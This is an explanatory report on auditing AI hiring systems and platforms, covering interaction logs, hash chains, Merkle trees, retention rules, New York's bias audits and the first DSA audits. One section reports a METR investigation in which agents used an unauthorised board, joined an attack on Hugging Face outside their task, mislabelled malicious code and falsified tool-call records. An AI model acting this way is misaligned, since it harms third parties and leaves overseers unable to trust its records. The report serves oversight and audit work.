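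Knowing who sent a message is a practical problem even among agents. In the messages between OpenAI's agents that METR studied, any agent could post under any name, and one wrote that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July, 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

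### Whether a person exercised judgment

Even an excellent record of what a system did may leave out how people used it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. Inputs, outputs, versions and errors can all look normal when the failure lies in how people delegate work, check it and correct it. The paper proposes logging when authority passes between parties, whether the system's actual role matches its declared one, when a person was supposed to check the work, how people corrected mistakes, and who was responsible for the final decision.

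The résumé model shows why this is plausible. The employer says the score is only advice. Of the 600 applicants, 432 score below the cut-off, and a recruiter confirms every rejection. An ordinary log would contain 432 rejections confirmed by a named person, which looks like thorough oversight. If the log also shows that the recruiter took 36 minutes, or five seconds per applicant, the review looks more like a formality.

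This example also suggests that some of the gap is easy to close, because start and end times are ordinary log data. Other parts are much harder. If the hiring manager privately told the recruiter never to override a score, the system would have no event to log, and the auditor would learn this only from an interview or perhaps an email.

A log that links each decision to a reviewer shows who approved it, but gives little evidence of whether the reviewer studied the résumé or just clicked a button. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that records the reviewer's identity, decision and comments, and overstates what this achieves by presenting it as putting the Act's human oversight requirement into practice.

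The argument about Article 12 is less convincing as law. The article requires the names of human checkers only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that legislators deliberately left the requirement out elsewhere. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more persuasively that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to show that effective oversight, the subject of Article 14, was possible. An employer with such a log might therefore comply with Article 12 but have trouble proving that it complied with Article 14.

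The evidence that the proposed records would help is also limited. The interaction-trace paper illustrates them with an invented hiring process and one real case. In that case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal did not need a detailed record of the airline's oversight to reach that decision, but such a record might have helped the airline find out why nobody had noticed the error.

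More logging could also change how reviewers behave without improving their judgment. Recruiters who know that the system times them may leave each résumé open for a minute while doing something else. An auditor could instead give recruiters a few made-up applications with obviously wrong scores and count how many they correct.

### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a company can keep this text with its other records. An auditor should treat the text as a lead to check, because it may not show why the model acted as it did.

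Suppose the résumé model wrote that applicant 417 lacked a forklift certificate. The auditor can add a certificate to the résumé and run the model again. If the score stays at 81, the missing certificate did not cause the low score. If removing the career break raises the score to 86, the break lowered the score, even though the model's explanation left it out. The hiring experiments with realistic prompts found a similar mismatch between the models' reasoning and their results.

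Developers can train a model's reasoning like any other output. If they reward explanations that sound fair, the model may learn to write them without producing fairer scores. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. This should make the reasoning more informative, but it does not guarantee that it is complete.

Written reasoning is most useful when it contains something specific that the agent's actions confirm. One agent METR studied wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", referring to Hugging Face's systems. If an agent writes this and then attacks those systems, it is hard to argue that the agent misunderstood the limits of its task.

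The absence of a stated plan to deceive is weak evidence that an agent acted honestly. In METR's scans, agents rarely wrote about hiding their actions from people. Yet one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under the label "isolated diagnostics". An auditor searching only for stated plans to deceive might have missed it, and the label would have misled anyone who relied on the agent's description of its work.

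Audit trails in general have a similar limit. Ojewale and colleagues write that a trail can establish the order of events, but not that one event caused another. An auditor usually needs an experiment to show causation, such as rerunning the model with one detail changed. METR could not do this with the main model in the incident because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

### What the records of OpenAI's agents could establish

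METR's August 2026 investigation is a demanding test of such records, because there were so many and some of the agents were trying to falsify them. The team's main sources were a copy of a message board that the agents had used without permission and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. The team pieced together the 1.2 million entries in the message board copy into more than 70,000 messages and files. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

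On its first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

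For the third visit, OpenAI provided every transcript from the period that matched a simple search for the message board. The team then traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. METR concluded that agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. That is slightly overstated based on this sample alone, because the share from missing agents could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. Many transcripts were also missing small sections, which left METR with a bit over 90% of the activity.

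OpenAI chose the first transcripts by a reasonable method, but those transcripts left out most of what happened. The investigators could measure the gap only because they had a second, independent record for comparison. An auditor of the résumé model could copy this check by picking rejection emails at random and looking for each one in the employer's log.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times. The team estimated when each action occurred from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the checks were concentrated where known times were plentiful, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The estimates are accurate enough for a history of the week, but not always for deciding which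 of two agents did something first.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had altered the record of a tool call so that the record showed a result the listed command had not produced. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. METR could not rule out subtler ones, and an earlier scan for deception had missed this behaviour entirely.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The team gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysing agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One failed to explain that the falsely labelled code was malicious. METR was not confident that it would have noticed if the analysing agents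 had lied.

Despite these problems, the records support several firm conclusions. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another communicated on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. The team found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually alerted anyone.

The agents' motives are less certain. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how an automated program would score their work. Its analysts classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 showed interest in the scoring program. But 89 also showed interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. Readers can check even less, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning.

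METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, and accepts that this could take weeks or months. Investigators would need the lifecycle records of training data, training runs and evaluations, as well as transcripts.

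The team used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days on site, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits free and raised the team's processing limit tenfold, and METR took no payment for the work. The team spent part of its effort estimating when each action had happened, which an ordinary log would have recorded.

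## How records are protected and how long they are kept

An auditor needs a log to have four properties. Integrity means nobody has altered the entries since the system wrote them. Completeness means no entries are missing. Authenticity means the entries come from the system or person they name. Availability means someone can still find and read them when a complaint arrives. A log can have some of these properties without the others. If the employer's system produced 600 scores but the log contains only 580, all 580 entries may be genuine and unaltered, yet the missing 20 could belong to the applicants who complained.

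Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), covers all four in a non-binding guide to records under the EU's AI Act, although it treats completeness as part of integrity. It recommends storing records on several servers, keeping a separate copy for people who only need to consult them, and logging who opened a record, when, from where and with what permission. These precautions are sensible, but neither the guide nor Articles 12 and 19 of the Act name a technique for detecting changes. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). For now, companies have to choose their own methods.

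### How a hash chain exposes a change

The usual method is a hash chain. The software calculates a short code, called a fingerprint, for each entry from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Each fingerprint therefore depends on all the entries up to that point.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it infeasible to find two records with the same fingerprint. To show the principle, it is enough to use a much weaker function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds 31 times the new score, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

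The résumé model gives applicants 416, 417 and 418 scores of 88, 81 and 74:

- 7 × 0 + 31 × 88 = 2,728, so the first fingerprint is 728.
- 7 × 728 + 31 × 81 = 7,607, so the second is 607.
- 7 × 607 + 31 × 74 = 6,543, so the third is 543.

Applicant 417 then complains that they missed out on an interview because the employer raised the cut-off from 70 to 85. Someone at the company changes the applicant's score from 81 to 61, so that it looks as if they would have failed under the old cut-off too.

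| Applicant | Original score | Original fingerprint | Score after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 | 88 | 728 | 88 | 728 |
| 417 | 81 | 607 | 61 | 987 |
| 418 | 74 | 543 | 74 | 203 |

An auditor who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 987 but finds 607 in the log. If the culprit has also replaced 607 with 987, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor gets 203 but the log has 543. If the culprit replaces 543 with 203 too, all three entries agree again. The auditor can then detect the change only with a copy of the original final fingerprint, 543, kept somewhere the culprit could not reach.

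Shortening the chain is even easier. If the culprit deletes the third entry, the remaining two are still valid, so the auditor needs the outside copy of 543, or at least a count of the entries, to notice the deletion.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small open-source program that builds such chains. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries, and the program detected the tampering every time. This follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly show that the program has no obvious bugs. Presumably none of the trials deleted the last entry, since removing it breaks no link. The trials also did not cover an attacker who recalculates the whole chain, which Nakrani acknowledges the program cannot detect on its own.

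### Finding one record among a million

To check one entry in a hash chain against the final fingerprint, an auditor has to recalculate every later entry, which could mean seeing other applicants' data. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software fingerprints every record, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the root, remains.

With four records, A, B, C and D, the software combines the fingerprints of A and B, and those of C and D, then combines the two results into the root. To prove that C is in the tree, the vendor gives the auditor C, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The auditor computes C's fingerprint, combines it with D's, combines the result with the combined fingerprint of A and B, and compares the final result with a root that the vendor provided earlier.

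Each time the number of records doubles, the proof that a record is in the log grows by only one fingerprint. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the vendor can prove that a record is included with 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes if each fingerprint takes 32 bytes. Applicant 417's lawyer could use such a proof to confirm that a record was in the log on the night of 14 October without seeing anyone else's records.

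Merkle trees already protect the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. *Right to History* (2026) proposes similar logs for AI agents, and cites earlier work in which 3 KB of proof was enough for a log of 80 million events. It also describes consistency proofs, which show that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's. These proofs do not guarantee that the log has not split into two versions, although the paper presents them as doing so. A vendor could show one tree to the auditor and another to the applicant, each consistent with its own past. Beshane (2026) points out in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that people can detect this only if they compare what they received or rely on an outside witness.

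A Merkle tree also doesn't show whether records were left out. If the vendor built it from only 580 of the 600 scores, each of those 580 would still have a valid proof.

### Signatures, timestamps and write-once storage

Anyone can calculate a fingerprint, so it gives no evidence of who wrote a record. A digital signature gives that evidence because the signer uses a private key to produce a code that others can check with the matching public key. The auditor must get the public key from a source other than the log, because a forger can easily put a new key beside a forged signature.

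Beshane's prototype issues a signed receipt to whoever requests a decision. An employer could keep the vendor's receipt for applicant 417's score, and if the record later vanished from the vendor's log, the receipt would show that it had existed. This is one of the few techniques that help show whether a log is complete, but it works only if someone outside the vendor keeps the receipts. Beshane also warns that a signature does not prove the model ran.

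Trusted timestamps make it harder to backdate a record. The vendor sends a fingerprint of the record to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. If the vendor's bias reviewer approved version 4.2 on 14 September, a timestamp from that day proves the approval existed by then. A form written in late October but dated September could not have a September timestamp. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) objects that such services still require trust in a designated authority, and proposes anchoring records on a blockchain instead. For a dispute over one job application, a timestamping service with no ties to the vendor is probably good enough.

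Write-once storage prevents changes rather than just exposing them. US securities rules long required stockbrokers to keep electronic records only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also accepted systems that let a firm recreate the original record after someone changes or deletes it. According to FINRA's *Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), such a system must keep a complete, time-stamped trail of all changes and deletions. Both approaches preserve false entries as well as true ones. If a recruiter records a review that never took place, the honest fix is to add a correction and leave the first entry in place.

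### Keeping the log out of the system's reach

A system should not be able to change the log of its own actions. Some of OpenAI's agents, for example, falsified the records of their own tool calls. A hash chain would have exposed this only if the true results had been added to it before the agents altered them. A safer design has a separate program copy each result directly from the tool and gives the agent's account no permission to edit or delete the copy.

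Many logging programs hold events in a queue before writing them to disk, and an intruder who takes control of the computer can alter the queue. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that authenticates each event immediately with a secret key, then replaces the key and overwrites the old one. An intruder who takes over at noon cannot forge an entry from 11:59, because the key for that entry no longer exists.

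An earlier system kept the authentication codes unencrypted beside the log entries, so an intruder could delete the most recent entries and restore an older code that matched the shorter log. Nitro encrypts the stored codes. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the computer regularly sends its logs to a separate, trusted machine.

These measures protect records against someone who breaks in, but much less against a company that has controlled the computer all along, since it could have copied the first key. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes a similar objection to Amazon's logging service, CloudTrail, whose integrity checks rely on trust in Amazon as the operator and so lose their value if Amazon is a party to the dispute. An outsider will ask of any log, "can I believe this one without believing you", according to *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European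 Commission's Futurium forum.

One solution is to send the latest fingerprint to an independent party every night. At 32 bytes a day, the fingerprints take up less than 12 KB a year. The company can then rewrite without detection only the records it has made since it last sent a fingerprint, so a busy system should send them more often. To replace a lost record, the independent party would need a full copy of the records, including the applicants' personal data.

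Dividing responsibility for the records also helps protect them. In one example, AESIA suggests that someone outside the system's development and administration could be in charge of capturing records, but it lets the system administrator manage their storage. An administrator who can change both the résumé model's settings and the log of those settings could erase evidence of their own mistakes, so the employer would do better to have someone else manage the storage.

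None of these techniques can reveal an event that was never logged. Beshane's prototype numbers its records and will not start if a number is missing, which exposes the removal of a record from the middle of the log. But an event that bypassed the logging program has no number, so an auditor needs a second source, such as the rejection emails, to find it.

### What protection costs in speed and storage

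The calculations take little time. Nakrani's program takes about 22 microseconds to record an event, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add it to an ordinary list in memory. That is 93 times as long, but still negligible if a language model takes a tenth of a second to answer. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

Other systems have very different reported speeds. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) lists about 130 events a second for a hash chain, while Nakrani's program handles about 44,600. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 a second for a Merkle tree, using less than 5 MB of memory. These systems did different work on different machines, so the figures are little help in choosing between chains and trees.

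Waiting for each record to reach the disk slows the system much more. Beshane's prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it replied before the records had reached the disk, but only about 242 when it waited for each one. The typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The faster method can lose records in a crash, including those for decisions that the company has already acted on. Beshane measured this on a single computer, after rebuilding the prototype because an earlier version did not reproduce its published speeds. A résumé vendor should almost certainly accept the delay, since even a million applicants a year is only about two a minute.

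Logging every operation of a busy server is difficult. In stress tests, Zhao and colleagues found that the logging system Nitro lost almost no data, while other systems lost between 31% and 98%. An auditor of a system under heavy load should therefore ask how many events its log dropped before checking for sophisticated tampering.

Storage costs little by comparison. Fingerprints for a million applications take up about 32 MB, and the résumés themselves need about 100 GB if each is 100 KB.

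### How long companies must keep records

The table compares the AI Act's minimum retention periods (EU AI Act, *Article 18*; activeMind.legal, *Article 19*) with those in two American rules. The first, the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), took effect on 1 October 2025, according to *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025). The second is an older securities rule, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012).

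| Records | Who keeps them | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk AI system (EU) | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk AI system (EU) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Employment records, including automated-decision data (California) | Employer | Four years from the record or the personnel action, whichever is later |
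| Certain stockbrokers' records (US) | Broker or dealer | Six years, the first two in an easily accessible place |

The two EU periods, which will apply to hiring software from December 2027, allow logs to be deleted long before test records. Three years after a rejection, an auditor could still read how the vendor had tested version 4.2, but the score it gave a particular applicant might be gone. Even with yearly audits, if the employer deletes logs after six months and the auditor arrives in January, no logs remain from the first half of the previous year. An employer that expects yearly audits should keep each year's logs until the auditor has finished reviewing that year.

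The duty also covers only logs that a company controls. If the vendor runs the résumé model on its own servers, the employer may not control any of the logs, so its contract should give it the right to copies. The vendor could also go out of business. Article 18 requires each EU country to set conditions for keeping a bankrupt provider's technical documentation available, but Article 19 doesn't require this for logs.

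California doubled its minimum retention period from two years to four. Its definition of automated-decision data includes a system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to customise it for a particular employer. Vendors may also have to keep records, because the rules treat an agent that screens applicants for an employer as an employer. The rules also make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to keep their test results.

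Once an employer knows of a complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case and any appeals are over, even if four years have passed. These include the applications and automated-decision data of everyone else who sought the same position. If applicant 417 complains, the employer could have to keep the files of all 600 applicants.

### Deleting personal data without breaking the log

Long retention conflicts with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need (minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen argues that the AI Act's six-month minimum helps a company justify keeping logs for that long. A company needs another reason to keep them longer, such as an upcoming audit.

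People can also ask a company to erase their data. Once the AI Act's duties apply, an employer that gets such a request three months after rejecting an applicant can generally refuse to erase the log, because the GDPR exempts data that the law requires a company to keep. After nine months, the employer must erase the data unless it has another ground for keeping it, such as defending itself against a legal claim. But if the applicant's details are in an entry in the middle of a hash chain, deleting them makes the chain fail its check.

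One solution is to put only the résumé's fingerprint in the chain, as Nakrani's program allows, so the employer can delete the résumé without disturbing the chain. After that, the auditor can still see when the model scored a document but can no longer rerun the model on it.

Beshane warns that fingerprints of short entries can reveal the entries themselves. If scores run from 0 to 100, anyone can calculate all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. The remedy is to add a long random number to each entry before fingerprinting it, store the number with the personal data, and delete both together.

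Alternatively, the employer can encrypt each applicant's data with a separate key and build the chain from the encrypted data. To erase an applicant's data, the employer deletes the key. This works even with write-once storage and copies held by outsiders, because every copy becomes unreadable. It fails if anyone has kept the key or a decrypted copy, for example in a backup. The GDPR does not specify whether deleting a key counts as erasure, so the employer should get legal advice before relying on this method.

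Even lawful deletion can distort an audit. In the hiring example, 120 of 400 men and 48 of 200 women passed, so the impact ratio was 0.80. If 40 of the rejected women had their data erased, the remaining records would show that 48 of 160 women passed, or 30%, the same rate as for men. The ratio would rise to 1.00 even though nobody had altered any scores.

The employer can prevent this by counting the applicants and passes in each group at several cut-offs before it deletes anything, and adding the totals to the chain. Totals for very small groups could still identify someone, so it may have to combine them. California already lets employers keep statistical summaries of applicants' race, sex and national origin instead of the original forms. Summaries expose less about each person, but an auditor could not use them to calculate the impact ratio at a cut-off the employer left out.

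Each deletion needs its own entry, with the application number, the date, the reason and the person who authorised it, so that an auditor can tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up. AESIA recommends that companies authorise and document all destruction of records, and get permission before destroying any that are involved in a legal case. Auditors also have to delete their copies eventually. According to VDE, the draft international standard on AI logging allows outsiders to receive logs only if they can guarantee that they will store them securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

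## What legally required audits have found so far

Two laws have required audits long enough to have a track record. Audits under New York City's hiring law, in force since July 2023, produce tables of impact ratios. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), outside auditors judge whether the largest online platforms met dozens of duties. The first DSA audit reports came out in late 2024.

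### Searching for New York's audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for New York's bias audits as job seekers would. In the autumn of 2023, they examined a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for a bias audit and for the notice that tells applicants about the hiring tool. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

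| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents.

The study can't show that the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. An employer may not use a hiring tool, may use one without knowing about the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may also still be looking for an auditor or be keeping its audit private. The students may have missed audits that were hard to find, and they could not see notices that employers sent by email or post. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

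Because the law's scope depends on how much weight an employer gives the score, two employers could use the same résumé model and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. When the researchers followed up by email, 26 employers replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits the students had missed.

The sample also leans towards employers that hire graduates into professional jobs. Warehouses and shops might post audits more or less often.

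For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues did a much longer search, spending hundreds of hours and finding 44 reports that covered 116 separate audits by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this comparison has the same weakness as the Cornell figures.

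The city keeps no central collection of audits, and employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. One report disappeared before the team could verify its data. As a result, there is no official record of whether the tools got better, even though the law requires employers to test them every year.

### Why the published results look good

The 13 distinct reports in the Cornell study contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.80. This is partly because the top group in each of the three comparisons (sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations) always has a ratio of 1.00, so at least three of the 23 ratios in a full report cannot fall below 0.80. Employers also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups made up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

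Interviews with auditors suggest another explanation. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, summarised by Wright and colleagues, auditors said that in their experience many, perhaps most, hiring tools fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

This kind of selection could easily produce the published figures. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and half the audits show a serious gap. If 25 of the employers with good results publish them, and only one with bad results does, 96% of the published audits will show no serious gap.

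Employers have a motive to hold back bad results. A poor ratio on a public website could help someone sue for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not protect the employer from such a suit. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city could fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for not publishing, assuming daily enforcement. They knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios in two categories. The employer did not reply to their questions, and may have removed the audit only because it had stopped using the tool.

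The auditors' accounts fit the incentives well and are a good reason not to treat the published ratios as typical of the market. They are not proof, because the auditors describe their own clients, who may differ from other employers, and nobody has compared the published audits with the unpublished ones.

In the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues also found opaque pooling of data, questionable test data and measures that did not match how employers used the tools. They calculated that many tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold once an auditor allowed for applicants of unknown race or sex. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reached similar conclusions about the reliability of the data in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for an audit firm, Eticas, and were developing software to produce these audits.

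The auditors are only partly to blame for this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave them to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also exclude some periods from the data if it discloses the choice. In interviews with Groves and colleagues, auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the rules let dishonest firms pick favourable results.

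### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of how DCWP, the city agency that wrote the audit rules, had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a detailed account. Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

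DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide for employers. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

One company can account for several potential violations, so 17 violations do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The group contained only companies that had published something. Neither count covers employers with no published audit, which are the harder cases.

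DCWP relied mostly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, to make complaints. Most of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. An applicant who does not know that software rejected them is also unlikely to complain.

Wright and colleagues understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power but rarely used it. DCWP defended itself by citing a shortage of resources, which suggests that the Comptroller was right about the law.

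DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help from another city agency and closer reviews of bias audits. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process to look for violations that no one had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations on the Comptroller's list.

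In January 2026, DLA Piper told employers that they might face a stricter approach, which was sensible advice given DCWP's promises. In April, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* went further and predicted a push towards proactive enforcement, which DCWP had declined to adopt.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers had stopped using AI hiring tools in response to the city's law, even though nobody was enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. These findings don't show whether applicants are better off, since they may now face a recruiter whose decisions nobody audits.

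### How the Digital Services Act audits work

The DSA requires audits of online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it designated as a search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Services designated during 2024 published their first audits in late 2025, so ChatGPT's first audit will probably appear in late 2027.

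Each service must hire an independent auditor every year. Some duties are simple, such as naming a contact point for authorities, while others are very broad. Platforms must handle reports of illegal content, explain why they removed a post, label advertisements, protect minors and describe how their recommender systems rank what people see. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights.

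*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", the higher of the two levels. The opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text of the law in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). An opinion other than "positive" must come with specific recommendations and a suggested timetable. The platform then publishes a report on how it will respond.

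A 2024 delegated regulation from the Commission adds rules on method. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes a draft that required auditors to account for three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a service without safeguards would breach a duty. Control risk is the chance that the platform's safeguards would miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too.

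Accountants often multiply the three risks to plan their work. Suppose a platform without safeguards would have a 50% chance of mishandling reports of illegal content, and its safeguards would miss the problem 40% of the time. To keep the risk of wrongly giving a clean opinion at 5%, the auditor's tests can miss the problem at most 25% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the safeguards catch nothing, the tests can miss it at most 10% of the time, so the auditor has to check more cases.

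In the first audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), in 2024, 79.5% of auditors' procedures checked outcomes directly, either alone or along with tests of controls, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). Many platforms had immature controls and poor documentation. KPMG's figures are useful, but it is itself a DSA auditor and therefore an interested party.

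### Opinions in the first three rounds

Three accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. EY's clients included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, Pinterest and Google's services. KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress, and Deloitte audited Booking.com. X hired FTI Consulting.

The table combines KPMG's figures for the first two rounds of audits. The second-round figures come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The numbers of services are calculated from KPMG's percentages.

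| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

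Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in 2024, presumably because it includes the two services without an overall opinion.

The overall opinions sound much worse than the results for single duties because one breach is normally enough to make the whole opinion negative. If a platform had 80 duties and an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion on each, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting through the audit without a single negative. Readers therefore learn very little from an overall negative opinion, and it is better to look at the duties one by one.

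Some of the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% probably reflects progress, but the figures may overstate it. Each year's percentages add up to 100 without the cases in which an auditor declined to conclude, so KPMG seems to have left those out. If an auditor reaches a negative conclusion one year and declines to conclude the next, the share of negatives falls although nothing has improved. Four services were also new in 2025, including Stripchat, the only one with a fully positive opinion.

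The rankings can mislead, as Wikipedia's results show. It was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, and it had the highest share of them in 2025. But its 2025 auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty within the article, so a single negative opinion could count several times.

The third round has no reliable totals yet, because some documents had yet to appear when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reported on it on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. In one audit published so far, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its whole site, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites.

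### Where auditors declined to conclude

An auditor who can't get enough evidence may issue a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion. In 2024, nine of the 19 services had several disclaimers. Some were for lack of evidence, but many were issued because the Commission was already investigating the duty being audited. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on such duties.

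The group argues that the Commission may hold relevant evidence that the auditor has not seen. That is true, but auditors never see everything, and they could state the limits of what they saw. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The practice means that auditors give no opinion on the duties where the Commission already suspects a breach. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers on their systemic risk duties.

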